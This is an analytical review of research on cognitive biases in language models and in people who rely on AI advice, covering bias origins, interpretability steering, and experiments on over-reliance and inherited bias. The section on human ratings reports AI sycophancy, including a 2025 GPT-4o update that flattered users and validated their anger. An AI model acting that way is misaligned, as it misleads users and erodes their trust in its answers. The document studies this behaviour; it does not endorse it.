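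Itzhak and colleagues conclude that the biases come mainly from pretraining, but their comparison supports a weaker version of that claim. A silhouette score of 0.104 is low, and models with the same pretraining were only about 11 percent closer to one another than to the rest. Chance also had a large effect. When OLMo was finetuned on Tulu-2 with three random seeds, its status quo bias scores were −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27, so a study that trained only one model could have reported a strong bias in either direction.

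The experiment may also have understated the influence of instruction data, because lighter tuning leaves more of the pretrained model's behaviour in place. To save computing, the researchers cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 and trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. Their version of T5 tuned on Flan scored 0.10 for belief bias on valid arguments, while the original scored 0.50. However, six fully tuned models that other groups had built from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B also grouped by pretraining, which weakens this objection somewhat.

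Even a perfect grouping would not show that human text caused the biases. OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as pretraining text, and the researchers did not repeat any pretraining with different text. The models are also all small and date from before 2025.

The swap compared tuned models with one another, while Gupta and colleagues' cue experiment compared models before and after tuning, so their seemingly conflicting results could both be right. Tuning could make a model responsive to its prompt in general, while pretraining could determine many of the particular answers it leans towards.

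Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, found a division of this kind in Olmo-3-7B (2025), though they studied arbitrary preferences, not reasoning errors. The instruction-tuned model said "Monarch" in all 30 trials when asked to choose a random popular butterfly, and it usually chose Monarch again in everyday situations, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation. It said 42 in 73 percent of trials when asked for a random number, but in only 13 percent of the everyday situations.

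Across 4,442 such questions, stable preferences like the one for the butterfly were almost as common after pretraining (9.8 percent of questions) as at the end of training (12.6 percent). Preferences that depended on the wording rose from 8.0 percent after pretraining to 25.0 percent after instruction tuning and 38.9 percent at the end. The more stable a preference was in the tuned model, the more likely it was to match the pretrained model's favourite answer.

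Retraining the model on varied answers cut stable preferences from 10.8 to 6.3 percent and wording-dependent ones from 25.0 to 14.7 percent. Vo and colleagues report that stable preferences are harder to remove, but for retraining this is true only if the drop is measured in percentage points, because both kinds fell by about two-fifths. A better prompt removed about 15 percent of the stable preferences and 23 percent of the wording-dependent ones.

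### How far human ratings explain sycophancy

Sycophancy is the bias researchers most often blame on training with human preferences. An early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), described pairs of answers by 23 features and estimated how each feature affected raters' choices. Other things being equal, raters somewhat favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs. The reward model trained on human preferences also favoured truthful answers, so the two tendencies can conflict when the user is wrong.

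In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) distinguished warranted agreement with a user from mistaken agreement. They graded answers in three sets of human ratings: HH-RLHF (paid workers choosing the more helpful answer), Chatbot Arena (votes from the public), and Community Alignment (raters from five countries). In all three, the two answers being compared were most often equally agreeable. When they differed, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59 percent of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52 percent of the time in Community Alignment.

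The first two figures are close to the 60 percent in the worked example, but they include many users who were right, so they don't by themselves show that ordinary ratings are enough to produce strong sycophancy. When users made valid factual claims, the more agreeable answer had an advantage of 14.5 percentage points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it had an advantage of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, and a disadvantage of 2.3 points in Community Alignment. How much raters favor agreement varies, and what a model learns from them depends on who they are and what the developers ask them to judge.

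Many developers now replace some human raters with a language model that follows written instructions on what to reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether well-meant instructions could cause sycophancy. They trained Llama 3.2 3B (2024) using rater instructions that either emphasised or suppressed values such as empathy and social harmony. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often when the instructions emphasised these values than when they suppressed them. Because only the instructions differed, this is good evidence that they caused the difference. However, the effect was small, the experiment used one small model, and the researchers had searched for values likely to produce the effect. Values picked at random increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

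Sycophancy can also arise without further training. In the same study, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points across 14 models. If a product remembers its users, that memory may therefore contribute as much to a sycophantic answer as the ratings used to train the model.

The best-known case in a product involved user ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as explaining that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that the changes weakened the main reward. This fits the theory,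 but it is a company's account of one update, not a controlled comparison.

### Looking inside the models

Experiments on a model's internal workings can show whether a bias is more than an occasional odd answer. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, examined anchoring in six small, older models, from GPT-2 (2019) to Llama 2 7B (2023). Instead of collecting answers, he calculated the probability that each model gave to every percentage from 0 to 100 after an anchor of 10 or 65. He then computed the average answer these probabilities implied:

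expected answer = 0 × p₀ + 1 × p₁ + … + 100 × p₁₀₀

The higher anchor usually raised this average, though the size of the increase varied widely between models. Anchoring in these models therefore shifts the whole range of likely answers. Valencia-Clavijo also removed parts of the prompt in every possible combination to measure how much the anchor contributed to each answer's probability. That contribution did not always grow when the answers shifted, so the two measures can give different results for how anchored a model is. Neither measure shows how the model's computation connects the anchor to the answer.

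Huang and colleagues, whose anchoring tests covered 11 models, tried to locate the computation behind anchoring in Llama 3.1 8B. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each passing its results to the next. The researchers ran the model normally, ran it again with the input corrupted, and then restored the original activity at one layer and one token at a time to see how much of the original answer came back. Activity at the anchor mattered only in layers before the middle. They conclude that anchoring is "shallow", meaning that it comes from early associations between words rather than later, more abstract processing. However, they traced only ten questions.

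They also tried to remove the bias by tuning two models on the models' own unanchored answers. The share of anchored questions fell by only 1.4 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B and 3 points in Qwen2.5 7B. A bias that starts in the early layers is evidently not easy to remove, at least with this light form of tuning.

Another approach looks for a bias as a direction in the model's internal activity. At each layer, that activity is a long list of numbers, h. Researchers average it over prompts that encourage a bias and over prompts that discourage it, and take the difference, v. They can then steer the model by replacing h with

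h − αv

where α sets the strength. If v represents the bias, subtracting it should make the answers less biased.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, tested whether a simple classifier could tell from a model's internal activity whether a prompt encouraged bias. They used Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, both from 2024. The classifier was at first over 99 percent accurate, but it had only learned to detect an instruction to think carefully, which appeared only in the prompts that did not encourage bias. The researchers then rewrote the prompts so that both kinds contained guidance of the same form, one calling a mental shortcut reliable and the other calling it unreliable. The classifier was still 97.8 percent accurate. Even this may show only that the models distinguish "reliable" from "unreliable", which they must do to understand the prompts at all.

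Steering, which subtracts a learned bias direction, reduced biased answers by 26 to 32 percent. For biases of judgment, such as anchoring, it also lowered Qwen's performance on other tasks by 19 percentage points. Subtracting a random direction also reduced bias, and the learned directions did only 1.6 percent better, so most of the improvement seems to come from disturbing the model rather than from removing something specific to the bias.

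Gupta and colleagues' steering experiment gave a clearer result. Subtracting the direction for a misleading cue corrected 7 to 20 percent of the errors the cue had caused in the five tuned models, while random directions of the same strength corrected less than 5 percent. The directions for different cues were often distinct. A user's suggested answer and a false record of the model's own answer both act as anchors, but their directions in Llama were partly opposite. Biases that produce similar behavior may therefore need separate remedies.

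Training on human text, instruction tuning and the network's design could each produce a direction, so finding one does not show where it came from. To investigate its origin, researchers can look for the direction at different stages of training. Gupta and colleagues found only weak traces of most cue directions in four of the five pretrained models. The clearest trace was for a user's suggested answer.

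### Tests that could identify human data as the cause

To show that human text causes a bias, researchers would need to change the text and leave everything else alone. They could pretrain three versions of a small model: one on the original text, one on the same text with examples of the bias removed, and one with those examples reversed so that, for instance, people's estimates moved away from the numbers they had just seen. If the text is the cause, the bias should shrink in the second version and reverse in the third. If it stays the same in all three, the architecture or a later stage of training becomes a more likely explanation. Each version would need several random seeds, given how much the scores in the swapping experiment varied.

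Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining the same model on different datasets but judged it too costly. Finding the passages that cause a bias would also be hard. Vo and colleagues searched Olmo-3's public instruction data for the source of 1,590 preferences and traced only a small fraction to a particular example. The rest probably come from patterns spread over many examples, which researchers can't simply delete. Adding artificial text with a known error would be easier, but it would show only that a model can learn a bias this way, not that existing models did.

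Testing the influence of human ratings would cost far less. Researchers could train two copies of a pretrained model on the same paired answers, one using the raters' original choices and the other using those choices after new raters had reversed any that rewarded agreement with a false claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used nearly this design in their experiment with written instructions, but with an automated judge instead of human raters.

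## Experiments on people who are given AI advice

People who consult an AI usually don't know whether its answer is right. To find out how well people tell good advice from bad, researchers run experiments in which they control the advice and know which answers are wrong. In the older experiments, the advice came from simple statistical formulas instead of chatbots, and the results seemed to conflict.

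### Why people reject some algorithms and prefer others

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to forecast how well business students had done, using facts such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts. Some participants first practised on 15 students. After each one, they saw the true result, together with the model's forecast, their own, or both. A control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for ten more students.

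The model was the better choice. In the first of the five studies, it would have earned people an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. But in all four studies that made the comparison, people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Of the 741 people who saw both sets of forecasts, 610 saw the model do better, and they still tended to avoid it. A human forecaster's errors were larger on average than the model's, but seeing them did not significantly reduce the share of people who chose the human.

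In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) seemed to find the opposite. They gave people identical advice and changed only its label. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, read that either an algorithm or other people had estimated 163 pounds, and guessed again. The average weight of advice was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for other people. The algorithm also had more influence on forecasts of song rankings (0.37 against 0.21) and of romantic attraction (0.38 against 0.26). But people gave even the algorithm too little weight, because the advice was an average of many people's estimates and they should have given it more than half the weight.

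The two sets of results are more compatible than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that Dietvorst's control participants, who had not seen the model make mistakes, also chose it more often than their own forecasts. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes either. They were also comparing its judgment with other people's, and their preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was their own judgment. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. People therefore seem willing to try an algorithm, but they quickly lose confidence in it when they see it fail, and they favour their own judgment.

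Whether people prefer AI also depends on the task. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), by MIT's Jackson Lu and seven colleagues, pools more than 160 studies. People preferred AI when they thought it more capable than humans and the task did not call for personal treatment, as in forecasting a product's sales. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results on consumers and found a slight average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation, which varied with the context and with how researchers studied it. Newer experiments with chatbots test whether people notice when a source is wrong, which a preference for that source doesn't show.

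### A chatbot secretly set to be right or wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people in total. Each person tried seven puzzles like the one about the bat and the ball, in which a tempting answer is wrong. Most could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024), as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short explanation.

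The first experiment had 359 participants, 121 of whom had no access to the chatbot. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the first and third experiments. The chatbot columns include puzzles on which people had access to the chatbot but didn't open it.

| Experiment | No chatbot | Chatbot set to be right | Chatbot set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Third, no rewards or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
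| Third, rewards and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

In the first experiment, access to a correct chatbot raised accuracy by 25.2 percentage points, and access to a wrong one lowered it by 14.3 (15 in the paper's abstract). Across all three experiments, when people opened the chatbot and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 73.2 percent of the time. In the first experiment, people opened the chatbot on 52.8 percent of the puzzles where it was set to be wrong. When they opened it, they followed it 79.8 percent of the time, so they adopted its wrong answer on about 42 percent of all the puzzles where it was set to be wrong (0.528 × 0.798).

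Many of those people would have been wrong anyway. The planted error was always the tempting answer, and people without the chatbot got 54.2 percent of the puzzles wrong. If the chatbot affected accuracy only when people followed it, about a third of the adopted errors (14.3 ÷ 42.1) replaced a correct answer. The rest replaced answers that would also have been wrong, although the chatbot may have made people more confident in their mistake.

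People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 for people without it, but their accuracy over both kinds of puzzle was only about five points higher. People who had received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

In the second experiment, a 30-second limit per puzzle reduced accuracy without the chatbot from 46.9 to 32.6 percent. People under time pressure did not open the chatbot more often (49.9 percent of puzzles, against 53.9 percent without the limit), and when they opened it, they followed its wrong answers at about the same rate. People under time pressure who used the chatbot at least twice still got 71.3 percent of puzzles right when it was correct, but only 12.1 percent when it was wrong. These people chose to use the chatbot, so they may also have differed from the others in ability.

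The third experiment offered half the participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3 percent of the time when they opened it, compared with 20.0 percent in the other group. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they had not simply become suspicious of everything it wrote.

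However, the rewards and feedback improved accuracy at least as much on the one puzzle each person solved without the chatbot. Without rewards and feedback, people's accuracy was 11.7 points lower when the chatbot was wrong than on that puzzle. With them, it was 18.7 points lower. The extra motivation may have made people better at solving puzzles in general, which would also help them spot a wrong answer, without making them less dependent on the chatbot. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, because the same people received both.

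### Is "cognitive surrender" different from automation bias?

Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They add AI, as "System 3", to the theory of fast and slow thinking. They contrast surrender with cognitive offloading, in which someone deliberately delegates part of a task but keeps thinking about it. They describe automation bias as a set of specific errors, and surrender as a broader dependence in which people stop deliberating.

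Their experiments don't measure that distinction. Shaw and Nave counted a trial as surrender if the person opened the chatbot, received a wrong answer and adopted it. This is an error of commission, one of the two kinds that Mosier and Skitka identified in cockpits. They did not observe how much the person thought first. Someone who studied the explanation and found it convincing would count as surrendering, and so would someone who had already reached the tempting answer and only wanted to check it. The measure of offloading is also odd, because it counts people who rejected the wrong answer and solved the puzzle, although they seem to have done the work themselves.

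In the cockpit experiments, Skitka's students had gauges that they knew were always right, whereas people solving puzzles could check the chatbot only against their own reasoning. The puzzle solvers also asked for the advice instead of having it appear automatically. Despite these differences, "cognitive surrender" is for now best understood as over-reliance on a chatbot plus a hypothesis about its cause. Testing the hypothesis would require measuring how closely people scrutinize the chatbot's answers, for instance by having them think aloud while they use it.

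### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave scored answers as right or wrong, but people can also decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice makes them less willing to do so. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could leave any question blank or say that they didn't know. The researchers chose details that AI would probably get wrong, and the model they used, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong.

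In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. The table shows the percentage of questions that people declined.

| How people received AI advice | Money at stake | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| On request, from a live model | No | 36 | 6 |
| On request, from recorded answers | No | 44 | 3 |
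| On request, with confidence ratings | No | 17 | 1 |
| | Yes | 21 | 2 |
| On request, with reminders of the stakes | No | 32 | 2 |
| | Yes | 41 | 8 |
| Automatically, with every question | No | 35 | 1 |
| | Yes | 39 | 7 |

Without money at stake, people with AI advice answered more questions but got only 9.2 percent of them right, compared with 27.5 percent for people without it. The advice therefore led people to give up answers they would have got right, as well as to replace blanks with wrong answers. Average confidence was 75.9 out of 100 with the AI and 29.6 without it. The abstract says that confidence "nearly doubled", but by these figures it was about two and a half times as high.

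Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would make people decline to answer more often and, wrongly, that access to AI would weaken this effect. AI access and money acted largely independently. Money made people request advice less often, on 4.53 of six questions instead of 5.27 in the experiment with reminders, and raised the share of correct answers among people with AI from 11 to 16 percent. But people with AI still answered far too often. Under the payment rule, they would have lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without AI.

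Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people who have just read a fluent answer set themselves a lower threshold for how much they must know before answering. The confidence ratings point to a simpler explanation, that people may have believed the AI without changing their threshold. When rewards and penalties are equal, answering pays on average if the chance of being right is above 50 percent. People with AI advice and money at stake reported an average confidence of 73.5, so by their own estimate answering was usually the right choice. The researchers acknowledge that they can't yet tell these explanations apart.

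### The effort of correcting an AI

In many jobs, people check work that an AI has already done rather than ask it for advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that mental shortcuts contribute to automation bias in this kind of work. In the experiment, 2,784 people checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves but labelled each one as coming from an AI. Each person checked ten figures, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which were wrong.

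Half the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the others also had to enter the right one. Participants with the extra step made fewer corrections and let more errors through. The Safety Report mentions this, but not that they also "corrected" fewer figures that were already right. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent against 66 percent, but the difference disappeared in a statistical model that adjusted for people's characteristics. The extra step made people more inclined to accept any figure, right or wrong, without making their decisions worse overall. It could still be dangerous in a job where a missed error does much more harm than a needless correction.

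Beck and colleagues also varied whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong. This made no meaningful difference to how people treated the other seven. That seems to contradict Dietvorst's results, but Dietvorst's participants saw the true outcome after every forecast, while the people checking emissions had to notice the errors themselves. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants also had no effect.

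People with a favourable attitude to AI missed more errors than sceptics did. The researchers measured attitudes for only 1,230 participants, and because they did not assign those attitudes at random, something else about the sceptics might explain the difference. Participants caught 82 percent of mistyped or invented figures but only 31 percent of those that broke a rule about what to count, so some of the apparent deference to the AI could be difficulty with the task. Everyone saw suggestions labelled as AI, so the experiment can't show how people would have done alone, or whether they would have trusted a human colleague's figures just as much.

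### Is it reasonable to trust a chatbot?

Someone who has found chatbots to be usually right has good reason to follow one on a question they can't answer. They can't tell that a researcher has made it give wrong answers. On this view, the experiments show what happens when someone makes a normally trustworthy source unreliable, and they provide little evidence about people's judgment.

Marcoccia and colleagues reply that relying on their AI can't count as sensible delegation, because it was almost always wrong. But whether delegation is sensible depends on what people knew at the time, and participants didn't know the AI's error rate. The researchers also found that GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered the same questions correctly, except the hardest one, so a participant used to those models could reasonably have expected good advice. The fall in correct answers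 is better evidence of a mistake, because some people evidently followed the AI instead of using what they knew. Even so, someone who only vaguely remembered a film might reasonably defer to the AI. The researchers accept that nobody has yet tested whether people become equally unwilling to say "I don't know" when the AI is usually right.

Shaw and Nave concede that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and that deferring to a statistically better system may even be optimal. But they argue that if people trusted the chatbot only because they thought it was accurate, feedback should have weakened that trust. It did, yet people who received feedback and rewards still followed 57.7 percent of the wrong answers they saw.

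Seven puzzles may be too few to outweigh long experience, though. Suppose someone has received 20 answers from chatbots, 19 of them right. If the chatbot then gets three puzzles right and three wrong, the combined record is 22 out of 26, or 85 percent. Following it on the next puzzle would still be reasonable unless the person had a strong argument for a different answer. People could find such an argument by working through the puzzle carefully, which shows that the tempting answer is wrong. Following the chatbot is therefore easier to call an error of judgment on the puzzles than on the film questions, where no amount of thought could reveal the colour of a uniform.

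The artificial error rates also greatly exaggerate how often an AI misleads people, but not necessarily how strongly people respond when it does. If a chatbot were right on 95 percent of such puzzles and people responded as they did in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, access to it would raise accuracy by about 23 points (0.95 × 25.2 − 0.05 × 14.3). But people tend to check automated aids less as their trust grows, so each error by a reliable chatbot could lower accuracy more than each error in the experiment did. Shaw and Nave kept the error rate at about half throughout, so their results can't be used to estimate the size of this effect.

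Participants may also have cared too little about the answers. Shaw told PsyPost that the experiments are "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of everyday AI use. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives some support to the concern about motivation. Five of the studies it covers found automation bias in paid online workers who had no stake or expertise in their tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. In seven others, experts did tasks that matched their real work, and three of these found much weaker evidence of automation bias while four found none. But several of the online studies also used hard prediction problems, so the difference may be due as much to difficulty as to motivation or expertise.

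## Experiments in which an AI's bias passes to people

A person who adopts a wrong answer from an AI has copied an error, but might still judge the next case well alone. Learning a bias is more serious because it changes how the person judges later cases. The AI's errors then appear in answers the person gives before seeing the AI's answer, or after the AI has been removed. A hospital can end copying by switching off a faulty program, but that doesn't remove a bias its staff have already learned. Researchers can't distinguish copying from learning if they record only decisions made with the advice on the screen.

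### From people to a classifier and back to people

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments, with 1,401 people in total, that tested whether people learn bias from an AI. The researchers first measured a small bias in people's own judgments. Fifty people saw 100 arrays of 12 faces, each for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were more sad, but people chose "sad" 53.1 percent of the time. This figure fell from 56.7 percent in the first block of trials to 51.9 percent afterwards.

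The researchers then trained an image classifier on these 5,000 judgments and gave it 300 new arrays. It labelled 65.3 percent of them sad, so a bias of three percentage points in people's answers became one of 15 in the classifier's. The classifier was capable of doing better, since it reached 96 percent accuracy when they trained it on the true answers, but people's answers were right only 63 percent of the time. When labels are that erratic, a classifier can match more of them by favouring the more common one, which is the majority effect described in the section on training. To check this explanation, Glickman and Sharot retrained the classifier on two new sets of labels, one almost entirely accurate and one random, both with the same slight bias towards "sad". The table compares the results for these two sets, the true answers and people's answers. Bias here means the number of percentage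 points by which the share of "sad" labels exceeds 50 percent.

| Labels used in training | Labels that were correct | Bias in the labels | Bias of the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| True answers, with 3% switched to add a bias | 97% | 3 | 3 |
| People's answers | 63% | 3 | 15 |
| Random answers, with a slight bias | 50% | 3 | 50 |

The last three sets had the same bias, but the classifier reproduced it faithfully when the labels were accurate and classified every array as sad when the labels were random.

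In the final step, 50 new people judged 150 arrays alone and called 49.9 percent of them sad. They then judged 300 more. For each, they gave an answer, saw the classifier's answer and could change their own. When the two answers differed, they copied the classifier's 32.7 percent of the time. Their first answers also showed learning. Although they gave these before seeing the classifier's answer to the same array, the share of "sad" first answers rose from 50.7 percent in the first block to 61.4 percent in the last.

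Glickman and Sharot also ran the same sequence with people in place of the classifier. Fifty people studied the original group's answers and then judged new arrays. They called 54.8 percent of the arrays sad, which was not reliably different from the original group's 53.1 percent. Another 50 people then saw those human answers. They changed their own answers in only 11.3 percent of disagreements, and their first answers did not reliably drift.

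This comparison can't separate the effect of the classifier's greater bias from the effect of participants knowing that it was an AI. Two further groups therefore saw answers with false labels. One group believed the classifier's answers came from a person, and the other believed people's answers came from an AI.

| Real source of the answers | What participants believed | Switched when the source disagreed | First answers "sad", first block → last block |
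|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | AI | 32.7% | 50.7% → 61.4% |
| Classifier | Person | 16.8% | 50.5% → 55.3% |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 49.0% → 54.6% |
| People | Person | 11.3% | no reliable change |

How often people switched their answers depended mostly on the source's label. They switched about a third of the time when they believed the source was an AI, even when the answers came from other people. The drift in their first answers depended on both the label and the real source, and was largest when a strongly biased source was labeled an AI. No group ended up more biased than the source it was watching.

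Participants may have had good reason to learn from the classifier. The researchers had told them that it was an AI trained for the task, and the procedure as described gave them no feedback on the right answers. Glickman and Sharot accept that it can be perfectly rational to adopt a system's bias if you believe the system is better than you are. Participants who did so still became biased, but more because they trusted a flawed system than because they thought carelessly.

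### Learning from accurate and inaccurate algorithms

The same process can improve judgment. In Glickman and Sharot's second experiment, 120 people watched 100 moving dots for one second and estimated the percentage that moved from left to right. After 30 trials alone, they worked with three simple algorithms for 30 trials each. One was always right. A second overstated the percentage by 25 points on average. A third made errors of about the same size, but in both directions. On each trial, people gave their own estimate and then divided the weight of a joint answer between themselves and the algorithm:

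joint answer = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × algorithm's estimate

Participants saw the algorithm's answer to each trial only after choosing w, so they could not copy it and had to rely on their general opinion of the algorithm.

With the accurate algorithm, people's average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. With the algorithm that overstated, their own estimates went from an average of 0.6 points too high to 2.7 points too high, a shift of about 8 percent of the algorithm's bias. In a follow-up, 50 people used only the biased algorithm for five blocks. The shift was larger, averaging 5.0 points, and grew by about one point per block. Random errors produced no reliable shift, as one would expect if people learn patterns and not individual mistakes.

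In the main experiment, the biased algorithm didn't make people less accurate overall. Their average error with it was 14.7 points, slightly lower than at the start. Practice may have improved their estimates while the algorithm shifted them in one direction.

People seemed poor at noticing this influence. Asked afterwards how much each algorithm had affected them, they rated the accurate one highest and the biased one no higher than the randomly wrong one. Glickman and Sharot add that the biased algorithm had influenced people as much as the accurate one. That claim is less secure because it requires putting a change in bias and a change in error on a common scale, and one of their two methods does so by dividing by the starting bias, which was close to zero. Finding no significant difference between the two influences also doesn't show that they were equal.

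Their third experiment used a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 (2022). When they asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85 percent of the images showed White men. A hundred participants first did 100 trials in which they picked the person most likely to be a financial manager from six faces of different races and sexes. Half of them then viewed sets of three generated images for 1.5 seconds at a time, while the other half viewed abstract patterns, and everyone repeated the task. The share of choices going to White men rose from 32.4 to 38.2 percent in the group that saw generated images and fell slightly, from 28.4 to 27.3 percent, in the group that saw patterns.

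Participants made these judgments after the images were gone, so they can't have been simply copying them. But the test followed immediately, and participants knew that the images were supposed to show financial managers, so some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for. No participants saw an equally skewed set of ordinary photographs, so the experiment can't show that AI images influence people more than photographs do. However, an image generator can produce more skewed pictures because it works faster than any photographer.

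### Errors that outlast the AI

In the face and dot experiments, the AI was still present between judgments. Vicente and Matute (2023) removed it in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*. Their participants diagnosed an invented disease from images of tissue made up of dark and light cells. For half the participants, samples with more dark cells were positive and samples with more light cells were negative; for the rest, the rule was reversed. A simulated AI labelled every sample correctly except those with 40 percent dark cells and 60 percent light, which it always got wrong. Participants working alone found even these samples easy.

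In the first experiment, 169 psychology students did the task with or without the AI. Those with the AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten problem samples, compared with 0.7 for those without it. The second and third experiments, with 199 and 197 people recruited online, added a phase in which the conditions changed. The table gives the percentage of problem samples that people misclassified.

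| Experiment and group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Second: with AI, then alone | 35 | 18 |
| Second: alone throughout | 6 | 5 |
| Third: with AI, then alone | 37 | 33 |
| Third: alone, then with AI | 7 | 37 |

People who had used the AI kept making the same kind of mistake after it was removed, while their errors on other samples stayed close to zero. Removing the AI reduced the effect by about half in the second experiment, but the reduction in the third was too small to be reliable. Doing the task alone first did not protect people from the bias. In the third experiment, 81 percent of participants reported noticing some of the AI's errors, but this was not enough to prevent the bias.

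Vicente and Matute considered two explanations. People who had stopped looking closely at the samples might have needed time to start again, or they might have learned a new rule from the AI. They favour the second, partly because of how people classified five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the AI had never labelled and the instructions didn't cover. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI classified an average of 2.9 of the five in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.2 for people who had not. Slowness in regaining attention would not make people favour one direction when classifying ambiguous samples.

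Learning a rule from the AI may have been reasonable. The AI was right about every other kind of sample, so its consistent verdict on this kind could suggest that the true dividing line was not at the halfway point, although the instructions had stated the line plainly. Results also varied widely between people. In the second experiment, the standard deviation after the AI was removed was 31 percentage points around a mean of 18, so many people probably inherited little or none of the error while some inherited most of it.

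The paper describes the influence as long-term, but the second phase took place in the same session as the first. The experiments show that people keep making a learned error after the AI is removed, but not that they would still make it the next day or after a colleague pointed it out.

### Copying social bias in hiring and first impressions

Two studies of social bias found strong effects, but they measured how much people copied the AI. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen job candidates for 16 occupations. Each screening offered five résumés. Four were matched for quality, two from White men and two from men of one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and the fifth was plainly unsuitable. Participants had four minutes to choose three people, so anyone who avoided the unsuitable candidate had to favour one group by two to one. They did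 the first screening alone and the next three with recommendations from a simulated AI. The table gives the estimated percentage of screenings in which people chose both White candidates.

| AI's recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 41 |
| Balanced | 49 | 54 |
| Moderately favoured White candidates | 75 | 70 |
| Only White candidates | 90 | 85 |
| Moderately favoured the other group | 25 | 23 |
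| Only the other group | 9 | 14 |

The researchers based the moderate level of bias on tests of three real language models. People matched this bias almost exactly. For high-status jobs, the AI favoured White candidates about 74 percent of the time, and people did so 75 percent of the time. People resisted a little only when the AI recommended candidates from just one group. Even those who called the recommendations poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs when the AI recommended only the other group.

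Because the four candidates were equally good, the AI's recommendation was often the only thing that separated them. Following it did not lower the quality of any single appointment, which probably made people more willing to follow it than if one candidate had been clearly better. Across thousands of appointments, however, breaking ties this way amounts to discrimination, and these results give employers little reason to rely on a human reviewer to catch it. Wilson and colleagues also found signs that people made less stereotyped choices if they first took a test of unconscious associations between race and status, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

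Wilson and colleagues always put the screening without AI first, so nobody knows whether participants would have kept favouring the AI's preferred group after the recommendations stopped.

In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments in which 782 people looked at photographs of strangers and picked the character traits that fitted their first impressions. Each trait had a score for how strongly people associate it with men or women, and the researchers measured stereotyping as the gap between the average scores for male and female faces. Participants judged 24 faces alone and then 24 with what they believed was an AI's advice, so the researchers could compare each person's choices with their earlier ones. The advice was a pair of highlighted traits in the first two experiments and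 a short description in the others, written by GPT-3.5 (2022) from traits the researchers chose.

Participants began with a modest bias towards gender stereotypes. Advice that fitted the stereotypes increased this bias, while advice that contradicted them reversed it, so that people chose more "masculine" traits for women than for men. Neutral descriptions removed the bias in the third experiment but not in the fourth, where GPT-3.5 could paraphrase the traits.

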